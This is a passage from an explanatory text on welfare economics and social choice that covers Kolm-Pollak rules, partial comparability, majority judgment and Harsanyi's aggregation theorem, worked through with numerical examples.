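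His example begins with a group that considers (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. A rule that counts the worse-off of two people twice, for instance, gives both options a score of 30. Doubling all the numbers and subtracting 10 turns the pair into (10, 10) and (6, 18), while halving them and adding 5 turns it into (10, 10) and (9, 12). Neither change should affect the group's ranking, so all four options must tie. A group therefore can't accept a small inequality for the sake of a larger total but reject a large inequality when the ratio of one person's gain to the other's loss is the same.

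Blackorby and Bossert show that, if differences in utility have a fixed size, the conditions in Maskin's theorem allow the utilitarian rule and a family of rules named after Kolm and Pollak. A Kolm-Pollak rule adds up e^(−γu) over all people, where u is a person's utility, and ranks the option with the lower total higher. The positive number γ sets how much inequality matters. As γ approaches zero, the rule approaches the utilitarian rule, and as γ grows, it approaches the rule that depends only on the utility of the worst-off person. With γ at about 0.24, (10, 10) and (8, 14) tie, as in Roberts's example, but the other two options do not.

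| Utilities | Sum | Kolm–Pollak total, scaled so that (10, 10) has 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 12 | 21 | 1.89 |
| 10, 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 8, 14 | 22 | 2 |
| 6, 18 | 24 | 2.76 |

When utilities have a common zero and their ratios can be compared across people, Maskin's conditions instead allow sums of powers. If all utilities are positive, such a rule raises each one to some positive power r and adds the results. When r is one half, (1, 9) ties with (4, 4), because the square roots add up to 4 in both cases. Multiplying every utility by 4 preserves the tie. Adding 16 to every utility breaks it, and (17, 25) beats (20, 20) by 9.12 to 8.94, because the same gap counts for less when everyone is far above zero. Rules in this family can also give utilities below zero more weight than utilities above it.

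Each of these richer scales removes only one of the two limits. Roberts concludes that a free choice of attitudes to inequality seems to need an independent yardstick that fixes both the zero and the unit. This requirement is demanding because, although most people understand the claim that Ann is better off than Ben, it is harder to say what it would mean for her to be three times as well off.

His criticism matters most to people whose views fall between utilitarianism and leximin, because they need the missing information. Utilitarians don't care how utility is distributed, and supporters of leximin give the worst-off full priority at every scale, so neither group needs it. Roberts suggests that when the information is unavailable rather than meaningless, a group may estimate it from people's incomes or from their preferences among other options.

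### When utility is not the only concern

Sen opened this line of research but came to doubt that a group should rely on utility alone. According to the 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers, he seemed by 1979 to have given up hope of finding even a minimally satisfactory rule of that kind. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people are responsible for their own preferences and that society should focus on how primary goods are distributed, meaning basic liberties and other things that every rational person presumably wants. Sen accepted the point about responsibility but replied that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A disability, for example, may keep someone from living as well as others do on the same income. He proposed looking at capabilities, the sets of things a person is able to do or be.

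The theorems apply even if the numbers measure something other than utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers refer to "individual evaluation functions" instead of utilities for this reason, and suggest that the numbers might stand for capabilities, primary goods or life expectancy. The same restrictions apply to these measures. If an observer can tell who has the better set of capabilities but not by how much, they can't add up capabilities across people, just as they couldn't add up utilities with only that information.

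This reply does not help someone who wants to weigh well-being against a different value, such as freedom from coercion. Suppose a group gives option x a bonus of 8 because it involves less coercion than y. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, x then beats y by 16 + 8 = 24 to 22. Doubling everyone's utilities preserves all the information in them, even when levels and units are both comparable, yet it makes y win by 44 to 40. Such a bonus also violates weak Pareto, because x can win when everyone prefers y, but accepting that violation does not solve the problem of scale.

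Roberts works out what remains possible without the Pareto condition. If levels and units are both comparable and the group uses weighted averages of utility, other values can influence the weights. For example, the worst-off might count for more under a coercive policy. If only units are comparable, the weights must stay the same. If only levels are comparable, a group could judge coercive options by their worst-off member and freer ones by the member in the middle. This favours freedom only if people's utilities are unequal. None of these rules gives freedom a weight of its own.

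*On the informational basis of social choice* (Fleurbaey, 2003) argues for a broader notion of information that also includes personal responsibility, feasibility, and features of the options other than utility. This shifts the question from which utility comparisons are available to which facts should count.

### Where the comparisons come from

A more basic objection is that the framework assumes comparisons between people without explaining what they mean. D'Aspremont and Gevers concede much of this. In their 1977 paper, they take the comparisons as given and discuss only how to combine them. In their survey, they say that an ethical observer must first choose a list of comparable utility functions, and that others may not accept it.

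In the cake example, the ranking of the divisions depends on this first step. An observer who equates utility with a person's share finds all the divisions equally good, while one who uses the square root of the share finds the most equal division best. Both may accept every condition of the utilitarian theorem, which doesn't determine whose utilities are right. The theorem does imply that knowing only which people are worse off doesn't justify adding up their utilities.

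Arrow described one way to give level comparisons meaning, which he called extended sympathy. In the 1963 edition of his book, he considered judgements that it is better to be myself in state x than to be you in state y. To make such a judgement fairly, people must imagine having the other person's tastes and abilities as well as their circumstances. For example, somebody who hates opera should not conclude that an opera lover with a season ticket is badly off.

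Three people and three options make nine positions, such as being Ann under x or Cat under z. Extended sympathy ranks all nine together, which provides exactly the information that level comparability requires. This ranking contains much more information than the people's own rankings. Without ties, three separate rankings of three options can occur in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, while nine positions can be ranked in 362,880 ways. Because the ranking doesn't show how far apart the positions are, it supports leximin or a rule by one position, but not a sum.

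It is also unclear whose ranking the group should use. Ann and Ben may both imagine being each other and still disagree about which position is better. The group then has to combine their rankings of positions, and the economist Kotaro Suzumura found that variants of Arrow's impossibility result apply here too. Kolm, Hammond and the economist John Harsanyi have each considered the idea that people would all share one preference if their personal characteristics were treated as part of what they are choosing. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this shared preference a "Holy Grail" and leave readers to decide whether it could prevent serious disagreement. There is good reason to doubt that it could, since a complete explanation of why Ann likes opera would not settle whether her life is better than Ben's.

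Hammond's version makes the comparison openly ethical. His observer chooses who will belong to society and which characteristics each member will have, and the utilities measure how much this observer values different people's situations. They no longer measure feelings in two separate minds, so Robbins's argument about introspection does not apply. But an observer with different values will arrive at different numbers.

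Later authors try to make the construction explicit. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) discusses measures that assign a number to each combination of a person's attributes and preferences. With such measures, critics can at least see which assumption makes two people comparable. Observers who disagree about the exact exchange rate between Ann's unit and Ben's may still agree on a range, which is enough for some decisions.

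## What rough comparisons can settle

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier writers had considered only the cases where welfare is fully comparable across people or not comparable at all. His theory of partial comparability covers the cases in between. It starts from a set of possible exchange rates between people's units of utility. The group adds up utilities at each rate and ranks one option above another only if the first has the larger sum at every rate.

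Roberts quotes an example that Sen used later, the burning of Rome. Sen thought we could easily accept that Emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. Suppose that 100,000 Romans each lost as many units on their own scales as Nero gained on his. The fire then raised the total only if one of Nero's units is worth more than 100,000 of the average Roman's. We can reject that possibility without knowing exactly how their units compare.

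### A range for Cat's unit

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's units are worth the same, and that one of Cat's units is worth c of theirs. The sums are then

- x: 10 + 6c
- y: 19 + 3c
- z: 3 + 10c

An observer can narrow down c by comparing particular gaps. Cat's gap between x and z is 4c. If the observer is sure that this gap is larger than Ben's gap of 2 between the same options and smaller than Ann's gap of 8 between y and z, then c lies between 0.5 and 2.

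Option y has a larger sum than x when c is below 3, and a larger sum than z when c is below 16/7, so it is the best option at every rate from 0.5 to 2. Options x and z both have a sum of 20.5 at c = 1.75, and their order reverses there, so the group leaves them unranked. To compare two options, the group only has to check the two ends of the range. The difference between their sums changes linearly with c, so an option that is ahead at both ends is ahead everywhere in between.

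| Range of c | What the group can rank |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | y above x, x above z |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | y above x, x above z |
| 0.5 to 2 | y above x, y above z |
| 0.4 to 2.5 | y above x |
| 0.25 to 4 | Nothing |

Narrowing the range can add to the ranking but can't reverse any part of it, because a result that holds at every rate in a range also holds in any part of that range. If c could be any positive number, the group could rank only the pairs on which nobody disagrees, and there are no such pairs here.

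Leaving x and z unranked is different from calling them a tie. If they were tied, any improvement to x would put it ahead. But suppose Ann's utility for x rises from 10 to 10.5. Their ranking now reverses at c = 1.875, which is still within the range, so the group still can't rank them. The missing ranking doesn't matter while y is available, because y beats both. If y drops out, the group needs some other way to choose between x and z.

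This theory avoids Arrow's impossibility by not requiring a complete ranking. It keeps only the comparisons on which the utilitarian rankings at all the exchange rates agree. The resulting partial ranking still meets Arrow's other conditions, with independence in its milder form, but it may leave some pairs of options unranked.

### How large the gains have to be

Only Cat's unit is uncertain in the example so far, but Roberts describes a version in which everyone's unit is uncertain. The ratio between any two people's units is at least b, a number no greater than 1, and therefore at most 1/b. Units are fully comparable across people when b is 1 and barely comparable when b is close to zero.

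This version leads to a simple test, which applies the exchange rates that are worst for the option in question to the utilities as they stand. At these rates, each unit is worth b for people who gain from the option and 1 for people who lose. The option is sure to have the larger sum only if b times the total gains is more than the total losses. If b is one half, for example, the gains must be more than twice the losses.

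| Comparison | Total gains | Total losses | Gains divided by losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| y instead of x | 10 (Ben) | 4 (Ann and Cat) | 2.5 |
| y instead of z | 16 (Ann and Ben) | 7 (Cat) | 2.29 |
| x instead of z | 9 (Ann) | 6 (Ben and Cat) | 1.5 |

The last column shows how large an error in the exchange rates each result can withstand. Option y is still the best even if any two people's units differ by as much as a factor of 2.

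Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that crude comparisons are enough to decide many public policy questions. His examples include moving wealth from the extremely rich to the very poor, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. In such cases the gains are many times the losses on any plausible scale. Crude comparisons are less likely to settle a dispute over where to put a bus stop.

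Pivato also argues that people can make rough comparisons. They often compare themselves with their past and future selves, who may have different tastes and personalities. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager, or save money because it will be more useful in old age. Pivato counts these as comparisons between different minds, and thinks it plausible that people can extend them to at least some other people. But people can remember only their own feelings, so the argument doesn't fully answer Robbins.

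An observer may also find the limits of the range as hard to defend as a single exchange rate. In the example, whether y beats z depends on whether an observer who allows c to be 2 also allows it to be 2.5. Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible rates instead. The group could then rank all options by their expected sums, or rank a pair only when one option is very likely to have the larger sum.

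The probabilities need a justification too, because treating all values of c as equally likely can give opposite rankings, depending on whose unit the group uses. If c is equally likely to be anything between 0.25 and 4, its average is 2.125, and the expected sums are 22.75 for x and 24.25 for z, so z ranks higher. If the sums are expressed in Cat's units instead, the value of Ann's and Ben's unit in hers also lies between 0.25 and 4. When every value in that range is equally likely, the expected sums are 27.25 for x and about 16.4 for z, so x ranks higher.

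Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, developed Sen's approach in another direction. In his procedure, a person's preference between two options gets more weight if it is strong relative to some norm. The group then has to agree on the norm.

### Knowing only which gap is larger

People may also know that one option is closer in value to a second than to a third, without being able to give the three exact numbers. Fishburn's *Theory of Social Choice* (1973) illustrates how such knowledge could help a group. One person ranks three options x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. If both feel that y is closer to their best option than to their worst, y seems a sensible compromise. If both feel that it is closer to their worst, the group might exclude it.

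Fishburn presents this as a use of intensity within each person, but adding up the utilities also requires a comparison between the two people. Suppose that both place y at 70 per cent of the distance from their worst option to their best. Then y has the largest sum as long as neither person's full distance counts for more than 7/3 times the other's. The limit rises to 9 if they place y at 90 per cent and falls to about 1.04 at 51 per cent. So if the group knows only that y is above the halfway point for both, it can be sure that y has the largest sum only when the two full distances count equally.

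The same kind of information can settle the choice that Ann, Ben and Cat face. Suppose the group knows the difference in utility between each person's best and worst options, which is 9 for Ann, 10 for Ben and 7 for Cat. Each person says only whether their middle option is closer to their best or their worst. Ann's utility for y is then between 5.5 and 10, Ben's for z is between 0 and 5, and Cat's for x is between 3 and 6.5.

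- In a move from x to y, Ben gains 10, while Ann loses at most 4.5 and Cat at most 3.5. The total rises by at least 2.
- In a move from z to y, Ann gains at least 4.5 and Ben at least 5, while Cat loses 7. The total rises by at least 2.5.

So y is the best option, although the rankings alone produced a three-way tie. Options x and z remain unranked against each other. If the value of Cat's unit is also uncertain, the two kinds of roughness combine, and y is sure to win only when c is below about 1.36, compared with 2.29 when the group knows everyone's exact utilities.

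Adding options makes an ordering of gaps more precise. Suppose option v is exactly halfway between x and y for Ben. He prefers v to z, so if x is 0 and y is 10, z must be below 5. If another option is halfway between x and v, and he prefers that one to z as well, then z is below 2.5. Each such step halves the interval in which z can lie, so comparisons of gaps can determine utilities when there are enough options.

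Numbers can also represent Ben's judgements only if those judgements are consistent. For example, if the step from p to q is larger than the step from r to s, and the step from q to t is larger than the step from s to w, then the step from p to t must be larger than the step from r to w. Roberts refers to a 1983 paper by the economist Kaushik Basu on such restrictions, and cites a 1991 paper by Walter Bossert for the earlier example in which the order of the gaps between x and y doesn't show which has the larger sum.

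*Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) uses orderings of gaps in a scoring rule that generalises the Borda rule. It compares people by the ranks of their gaps. A simple rule of this kind gives each person's smallest gap a size of 1, the next 2 and the largest 3.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 5 | 4 |

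This breaks the Borda tie in favour of y by assuming that Ann's largest gap matters as much as Ben's or Cat's. Nothing in their orderings supports that assumption.

### Between ordinal and cardinal

Mandler (2001), in *Compromises Between Cardinality and Ordinality in Preference Theory and Social Choice*, studies assumptions that require more than a ranking but less than a full cardinal scale. He describes people by sets of utility functions, much as Sen described a group by a set of exchange rates. One of these assumptions is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of income adds less utility than the one before. It implies that a rise in income from 10 to 20 is worth more than a rise from 80 to 90, but it doesn't determine how much more.

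Mandler shows that this assumption is enough to justify utilitarian advice on redistribution. Suppose two people have incomes of 90 and 10 and get utility from income in the same way. If the richer one gives 10 to the poorer one, total utility must rise, because the gain from 10 to 20 is larger than the loss from 90 to 80 under every utility function with diminishing marginal utility.

A wasteful transfer is harder to judge. Suppose the richer person gives up 20 but only 10 reaches the poorer one, so the incomes become 70 and 20. If utility is the square root of income, the total rises from 12.6 to 12.8. If utility is almost proportional to income, the total falls. Knowing only that marginal utility diminishes, we can't tell whether the transfer raises the total. The example also assumes that both people have the same utility function, which is a strong comparison between them.

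DeMeyer and Plott (1971), in *A Welfare Function Using "Relative Intensity" of Preference*, separate the problem of measuring intensity from that of building the measure into a voting rule, and they set the first aside. They take a measure of "relative intensity" as given and assume that it has the properties of the positive real numbers, so one intensity can be two or three times another, which an ordering of gaps can't express. A group that wants to use such a rule must still find a measure and decide whether a 2 from Ann means the same as a 2 from Ben.

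### Grades instead of numbers

Voters may find it easier to describe an option in words. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment, a voting method in which each voter grades every option. Laraki suggests six grades: Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Inadequate. An option's majority grade is its median, the middle grade when all its grades are in order. With an even number of voters, it is the lower of the two middle grades. The option with the highest majority grade wins. To break a tie, vote counters remove one copy of the shared median from each tied option and compare the new medians, repeating until they differ.

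Suppose five voters have to choose what their town should build.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Excellent | Excellent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Library | Very good | Very good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Pool | Good | Good | Very good | Poor | Poor | Good |

The library and the pool tie with a median of Good, so each loses one Good. The library now has two grades of Very good and two of Poor, while the pool has one Very good, one Good and two of Poor. The lower middle grade is Poor for both, so each loses one Poor. The library's median is now Very good and the pool's is Good, so the library wins.

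Majority judgment assumes that a grade means the same whoever gives it, so that one voter's Good is a better judgement than another's Acceptable. This is level comparability on an ordinal scale. Voters don't have to agree on how much better Good is than Acceptable, because the median depends only on the order of the grades. Apart from its tie-breaking, majority judgment is a rule by one position, the median.

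But Balinski and Laraki do not regard grades as measures of welfare or even preference. The lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division* quote a passage from their book in which a judge dislikes a wine but gives it a high grade for its merits. On this view, voters need shared standards, and nobody has to compare their feelings. That is plausible for trained wine judges. But in a vote between a park and a library, people with the same standards may still stand to gain very different amounts, and their grades needn't reflect this.

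Laraki argues that a common language of grades helps to overcome the paradoxes of Condorcet and Arrow. The library's majority grade depends only on the grades voters give the library, so the result can't be a cycle, and the park and the library stay in the same order if the pool drops out. This holds only if voters keep their grades when the list of options changes. Someone who always calls the best available option Excellent is giving a ranking, so the argument depends on whether voters use the grades alike.

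### Objections to majority judgment

One objection is that the method can override large majorities. In the example, four of the five voters prefer the park to the library, and four prefer it to the pool, yet the park comes last. In *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule*, Balinski and Laraki (2017) respond by challenging majority rule itself, even in elections with only two candidates.

A small example supports their challenge. Three voters grade candidate A as Excellent, Good and Poor, and candidate B, in the same order, as Inadequate, Very good and Acceptable. Two of the three prefer B. But sorted from best to worst, B's grades are Very good, Acceptable and Inadequate, each lower than A's grade in the same position. If grades mean the same thing for every voter, there is a strong case for A that majority rule doesn't take into account.

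This doesn't justify the library's victory, however. When each option's grades are sorted, the park's are higher in four of the five places, and the library's are higher only in the middle. For the library to have the larger total utility, voter 3's step from Acceptable to Good would have to outweigh two steps from Very good to Excellent and two from Poor to Acceptable. Majority judgment doesn't compare the sizes of these steps. Overriding a majority can be reasonable when the minority has more at stake, but the median can override one whether or not the minority does.

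Another objection is that people can harm their preferred option by voting. Suppose three voters grade option p as Excellent, Very good and Inadequate, and all three grade option q as Good. Option p wins, with a median of Very good. Two more voters then grade p as Poor and q as Inadequate. They prefer p, but their votes lower its median to Poor, while q's stays at Good, so q wins. A defender can reply that the two voters were asked to judge each option and got the lower grades they wanted, but this doesn't help them if they care which option wins.

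The economist Jean-François Laslier criticised majority judgment in an article. Balinski replied in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, rejecting the article as "a very strange description" of the method, its properties and its "supposed paradoxes".

Defenders also say the method resists tactical voting, and Laraki presents it as an answer to which methods are hardest to manipulate. If voter 1 raises the library's grade from Very good to Excellent, the library's median stays the same, whereas an average would rise. But voter 4, who prefers the park to the library, can make the park win by raising its grade from Acceptable to Excellent. Three of the park's five grades are then Excellent, so its median rises from Acceptable to Excellent.

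## Distances inferred from choices between gambles

Grades depend on how each voter uses the grading scale. Choices between gambles can show how far apart a person's options are without the person having to grade them. Suppose Ann ranks x above y and y above z, and can have either y for certain or a gamble that gives x with some chance and z otherwise. She takes the gamble when x is nearly certain and refuses it when z is nearly certain. If she is indifferent when the chance of x is 8/9, then y lies eight-ninths of the way from z to x on her preference scale.

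In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based a theory of utility on choices between gambles. They compared utility to temperature, which could only be ranked from colder to hotter until thermometry gave it a scale. The philosopher Hilary Greaves quotes the passage in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

### What the axioms fix

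The same question recovers the spacing of all three people's utilities in the earlier example.

| | Middle option | Gamble that is exactly as good |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (10, 9, 1) | y | x with chance 8/9, z with chance 1/9 |
| Ben (0, 10, 2) | z | y with chance 1/5, x with chance 4/5 |
| Cat (6, 3, 10) | x | z with chance 3/7, y with chance 4/7 |

These fractions measure distances only if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent. The theory requires those preferences to satisfy three axioms. Getting an option for certain also counts as a gamble.

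- Ordering: the person ranks all gambles, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle.
- Continuity: if the person prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Substitution: the person prefers p to q exactly when they prefer a gamble that gives p with chance λ and r otherwise to one that gives q with chance λ and r otherwise. This holds for every r and every λ above zero.

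The usual name for the last axiom is "independence", but it is a different condition from Arrow's.

Substitution lets us reduce any gamble to a chance of Ann's best option. If her utility is 1 for x and 0 for z, then it is 8/9 for y. In a coin toss between y and z, we can replace y with the gamble she finds equally good, which gives x with chance 8/9 and z otherwise. The coin toss then gives x with chance 1/2 × 8/9 = 4/9, so its utility is 4/9. She must prefer it to a gamble that gives x with chance 0.4 and z otherwise. In general, she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of her utilities for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

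The choice of 1 for x and 0 for z was arbitrary. If x is 10 and z is 1, then y is 9, and Ann's preferences among gambles are the same. The axioms fix each person's utilities up to the choice of zero and unit, so each person has a separate cardinal scale. The gambles show that Ann's gap between y and z is eight times her gap between x and y, but not how either gap compares with one of Ben's.

Real choices may not satisfy the axioms. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, mention research that casts doubt on expected utility as a description of behaviour. They also note that expected utility generally fails when people must make decisions before they learn a gamble's result. For example, someone waiting for a military draft lottery has to plan a life in the meantime and may value an early answer.

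### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarians before the 1950s argued for their doctrine but took the adding for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out. An argument for it came from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem has three premises:

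1. Each individual's preferences among gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
2. The group's preferences among the same gambles satisfy them too.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

Then, for any von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions v₁, …, vₙ for the individuals and v for the group, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that

v = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b.

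The third premise allows zero or negative weights. If the group also satisfies strong Pareto for gambles, we can choose weights that are all positive.

Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but the idea is simple. With only two people, Ann and Ben, we can plot each gamble as a point whose coordinates are Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. The points for x, y and z are (10, 0), (9, 10) and (1, 2), and the gambles among them fill the triangle with these corners.

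1. If two gambles share a point, Ann and Ben are both indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point.
2. A coin toss between x and y lies halfway between their points, at (9.5, 5). Because the group satisfies the axioms, its utility for the coin toss is halfway between its utilities for x and y. The same holds for every other mixture.
3. The group's utility therefore changes at a steady rate along every straight line. The only functions that do this have the form a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b.

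Points that the group finds equally good lie on parallel straight lines. If a rule gave extra weight to whoever had less of this kind of utility, the lines would be curved, which step 2 rules out.

### Why the weights remain open

The theorem derives weights from preferences the group already has, but it doesn't determine which weights the group should have. The group prefers y if Ann, Ben and Cat each have a weight of 1, and z if Cat's weight is raised to 4. In both cases it respects unanimity and satisfies the axioms, as it would with any other positive weights. To choose between y and z, the group needs an exchange rate between Cat's units and the others', which the theorem can't provide.

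Sometimes we can't work out the weights from the group's preferences. The three sets of weights below produce the same preferences among all gambles over x, y and z, because the gaps between the group's utilities are the same in every row.

| Weights for Ann, Ben and Cat | Group's utility for x | For y | For z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 22 | 13 |
| 1.46, 1.31, 1.88 | 25.88 | 31.88 | 22.88 |
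| 0.08, 0.38, −0.76 | −3.76 | 2.24 | −6.76 |

In the last row, Cat's weight is negative. Adding a fourth option, w, can determine the weights. Suppose w is as good as x for Ann and Ben but gives Cat a utility of 7 instead of 6. If the group's utility is also 1 higher for w than for x, and the other gaps are unchanged, only the first row fits. In general, the weights are unique exactly when nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*).

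D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, derive equal weights by adding anonymity. They hold everyone's preferences fixed, let the utility numbers vary, and require the group to treat equal lists of utilities alike. Under these conditions, the group's substitution axiom has the same effect as unit comparability. Suppose we mix every option with the same gamble r, leaving chance λ of the original option. Everyone's utilities are then multiplied by λ, and each person's are shifted by their own amount. This changes the unit equally for everyone and the zero separately for each person, and the axiom requires the group's ranking to stay the same.

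But anonymity is a fair requirement only after someone has chosen a scale for Cat, and we can't use her choices between gambles to pick it, because they are the same on every possible scale.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument that does include comparisons between people. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of the group, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The argument assumes that both the observer's and the individuals' preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms. It also needs a principle of acceptance, by which the observer adopts Cat's preferences when choosing among gambles in which the observer is certain to be Cat. The observer then ranks the options by a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With the original numbers, the expected utility is 16/3 for x, 22/3 for y and 13/3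 for z.

Arrow's extended sympathy is a ranking of positions, such as being Ann under x or Cat under z. Harsanyi's observer also ranks gambles over these positions, which fixes the distances between the positions. Under the original numbers, for instance, being Cat under x is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of being Ben under y and a 40 per cent chance of being Ben under x.

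The principle of acceptance doesn't require this judgement. Another observer might value Cat's three positions at 24, 12 and 40 and leave Ann's and Ben's as they are. That observer would still adopt all of Cat's own preferences, and would choose z. The argument shows what form the comparisons could take, but two impartial observers can still disagree about them.

One can also reject the assumption that the observer maximises expected utility. Rawls used a similar veil of ignorance but argued that people behind it would focus on the worst position they might end up in. And a critic may doubt that a self-interested choice made in ignorance is a guide to what is morally better.

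### Whether the numbers measure welfare

A person may refuse a gamble because the possible gain is small, or because they dislike taking risks. Suppose that we could measure welfare directly on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility were the square root of their welfare. Each person would then be indifferent between a certain welfare of 25 and a coin toss between 100 and 0, since both have an expected utility of 5.

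Two such people face a choice between welfare levels of (100, 0) and (36, 36). The sums of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are 10 and 12, so a group that weights both people equally prefers the second. But total welfare is 100 in the first and 72 in the second, so a traditional utilitarian prefers the first.

Sen objected that Harsanyi had found a sum without showing that it was a sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote his complaint that "there is no independent concept of individual utilities" in the argument. The economist John Weymark added that expected utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences among gambles. We could just as well square everyone's expected utilities, which would preserve every preference. The group would then add up the square roots of the new numbers, so the fact that it adds up the original numbers has no significance by itself.

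Harsanyi replied that if a group relies on people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to choose its policies, refusing to call them measures of welfare is a "camouflage operation". According to Greaves, this misses Sen's point. Sen believed that distances in welfare exist independently of these utilities. In a dialogue he invented, the character who speaks for him says that his welfare numbers come from introspection and that he wouldn't expect anyone to find them in his observed behaviour. Sen's objection depends on an independent measure of welfare existing, or at least being possible.

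Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's measure of welfare for the sake of argument and consider a traditional utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, if people's situations vary enough, each person's welfare must then be one of that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions.

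The two people with square-root utilities show why. Consider a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100). Each person has an expected utility of 5 from the toss and 6 from (36, 36), so both prefer (36, 36). But the traditional utilitarian thinks either result of the toss is better than (36, 36), and must therefore prefer the toss if the axioms hold, which contradicts unanimity. Someone who insists on adding up welfare in this case has to give up either expected utility for the group or unanimity about gambles.

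The objection therefore matters less for the group's decision than for the history of utilitarianism. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and gives the two people equal weight must choose (36, 36), whether or not we call the reason welfare. A critic who prefers (100, 0) needs to argue against a premise.

The philosopher John Broome defends Harsanyi by questioning whether we have any prior idea of how much better one thing is than another. In passages quoted by Jake Nebel, he argues that one benefit "counts for more" than another if it is better to bring it about, so ethical judgements help to determine the measure of good. On this view, the general good equals the total of people's good because of how the quantity gets its meaning. The drawback is that we can't use the total to find out which benefits count for more. Nebel disagrees and prefers the view that there is an independent way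 to compare people. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) credits Broome and Mathias Risse with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that their proposal settles the normative question.

Greaves argues that the word "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory. Similarly, if one cube is "twice as big" as another, it may have twice the side length, surface area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which. She thinks Harsanyi chose one precise meaning of "well-being" among several that past usage allowed. Gambles are a sensible basis for that meaning because people's choices between them reveal how much a change matters to them.

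Greaves's defence requires that no other scale already fits the word better. She considers three candidates: the number of distinct steps of happiness between two states, some physical quantity in the brain on which happiness depends, and the sum of separate parts of a life, such as health and housing. The first works only if the number of steps is finite, and the second depends on unsettled neuroscience. The third requires that the value of better housing not depend on a person's health, which is doubtful. But Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum, so even if she is right about the word, the group still has to find the weights.

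### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying the substitution axiom to a group. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two people with identical claims to it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a coin to decide who gets it. The group is indifferent between the two recipients. By substitution, the coin toss is as good as one that gives the good to the first person whichever way it lands, so it is no better than giving that person the good outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

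Harsanyi answered in 1975 that giving moral value to artificial lotteries would lead to very counterintuitive policies. Broome and others have replied that the description of an outcome should include fairness. Receiving the good after a fair toss is then a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism, and the group can prefer the toss without violating the axiom. This reply is reasonable, but the axioms cover all gambles over the outcomes, including one in which the first person is certain to receive the good by a fair toss. It is hard to say what that would mean.

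Epstein and Segal agree with Diamond and change the axiom. They require that if the group is indifferent between p and q, a gamble with a 1/3 chance of p and a 2/3 chance of q is as good as one with the chances reversed. If the two people also have opposed preferences between p and q, the group must strictly prefer a coin toss between p and q to either one. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, these requirements allow only quadratic rules, which can include products of people's expected utilities.

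One such rule is u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. If the good is worth 1 to whoever receives it and going without is worth 0, then giving it to either person scores 1. A lottery with chances of 1/3 and 2/3 scores about 1.22, and a fair coin toss scores 1.25. A group that wants to favor fairness in this way has to choose how much weight to give the product, and also find a common scale for the two people.

People who care about equality may object to the unanimity premise instead. Suppose one coin toss decides whether both people get a good or neither does, while another decides which of them gets it. Each person has a one-half chance either way and is indifferent, so under the premise the group must be indifferent too, even though only the first toss leaves them equal. If people also disagree about probabilities, unanimity usually conflicts with expected utility for the group, since Ann and Ben may both favour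 a bet only because each expects to win it.

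## Ways to put different people on a common unit

Harsanyi's theorem represents a group's preferences as a weighted sum of individual utilities but does not determine the weights. One can set them by picking a quantity defined on each person's own utility scale, such as the gap between their best and worst options, and counting it equally for everyone. Proposals differ in which quantity they use, and the choice can change which option wins.

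### Equal ranges

Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's utilities the same range. If a person's utilities run from m to M, the rule replaces each utility u with (u − m) / (M − m) and adds up the results across people.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Cat | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
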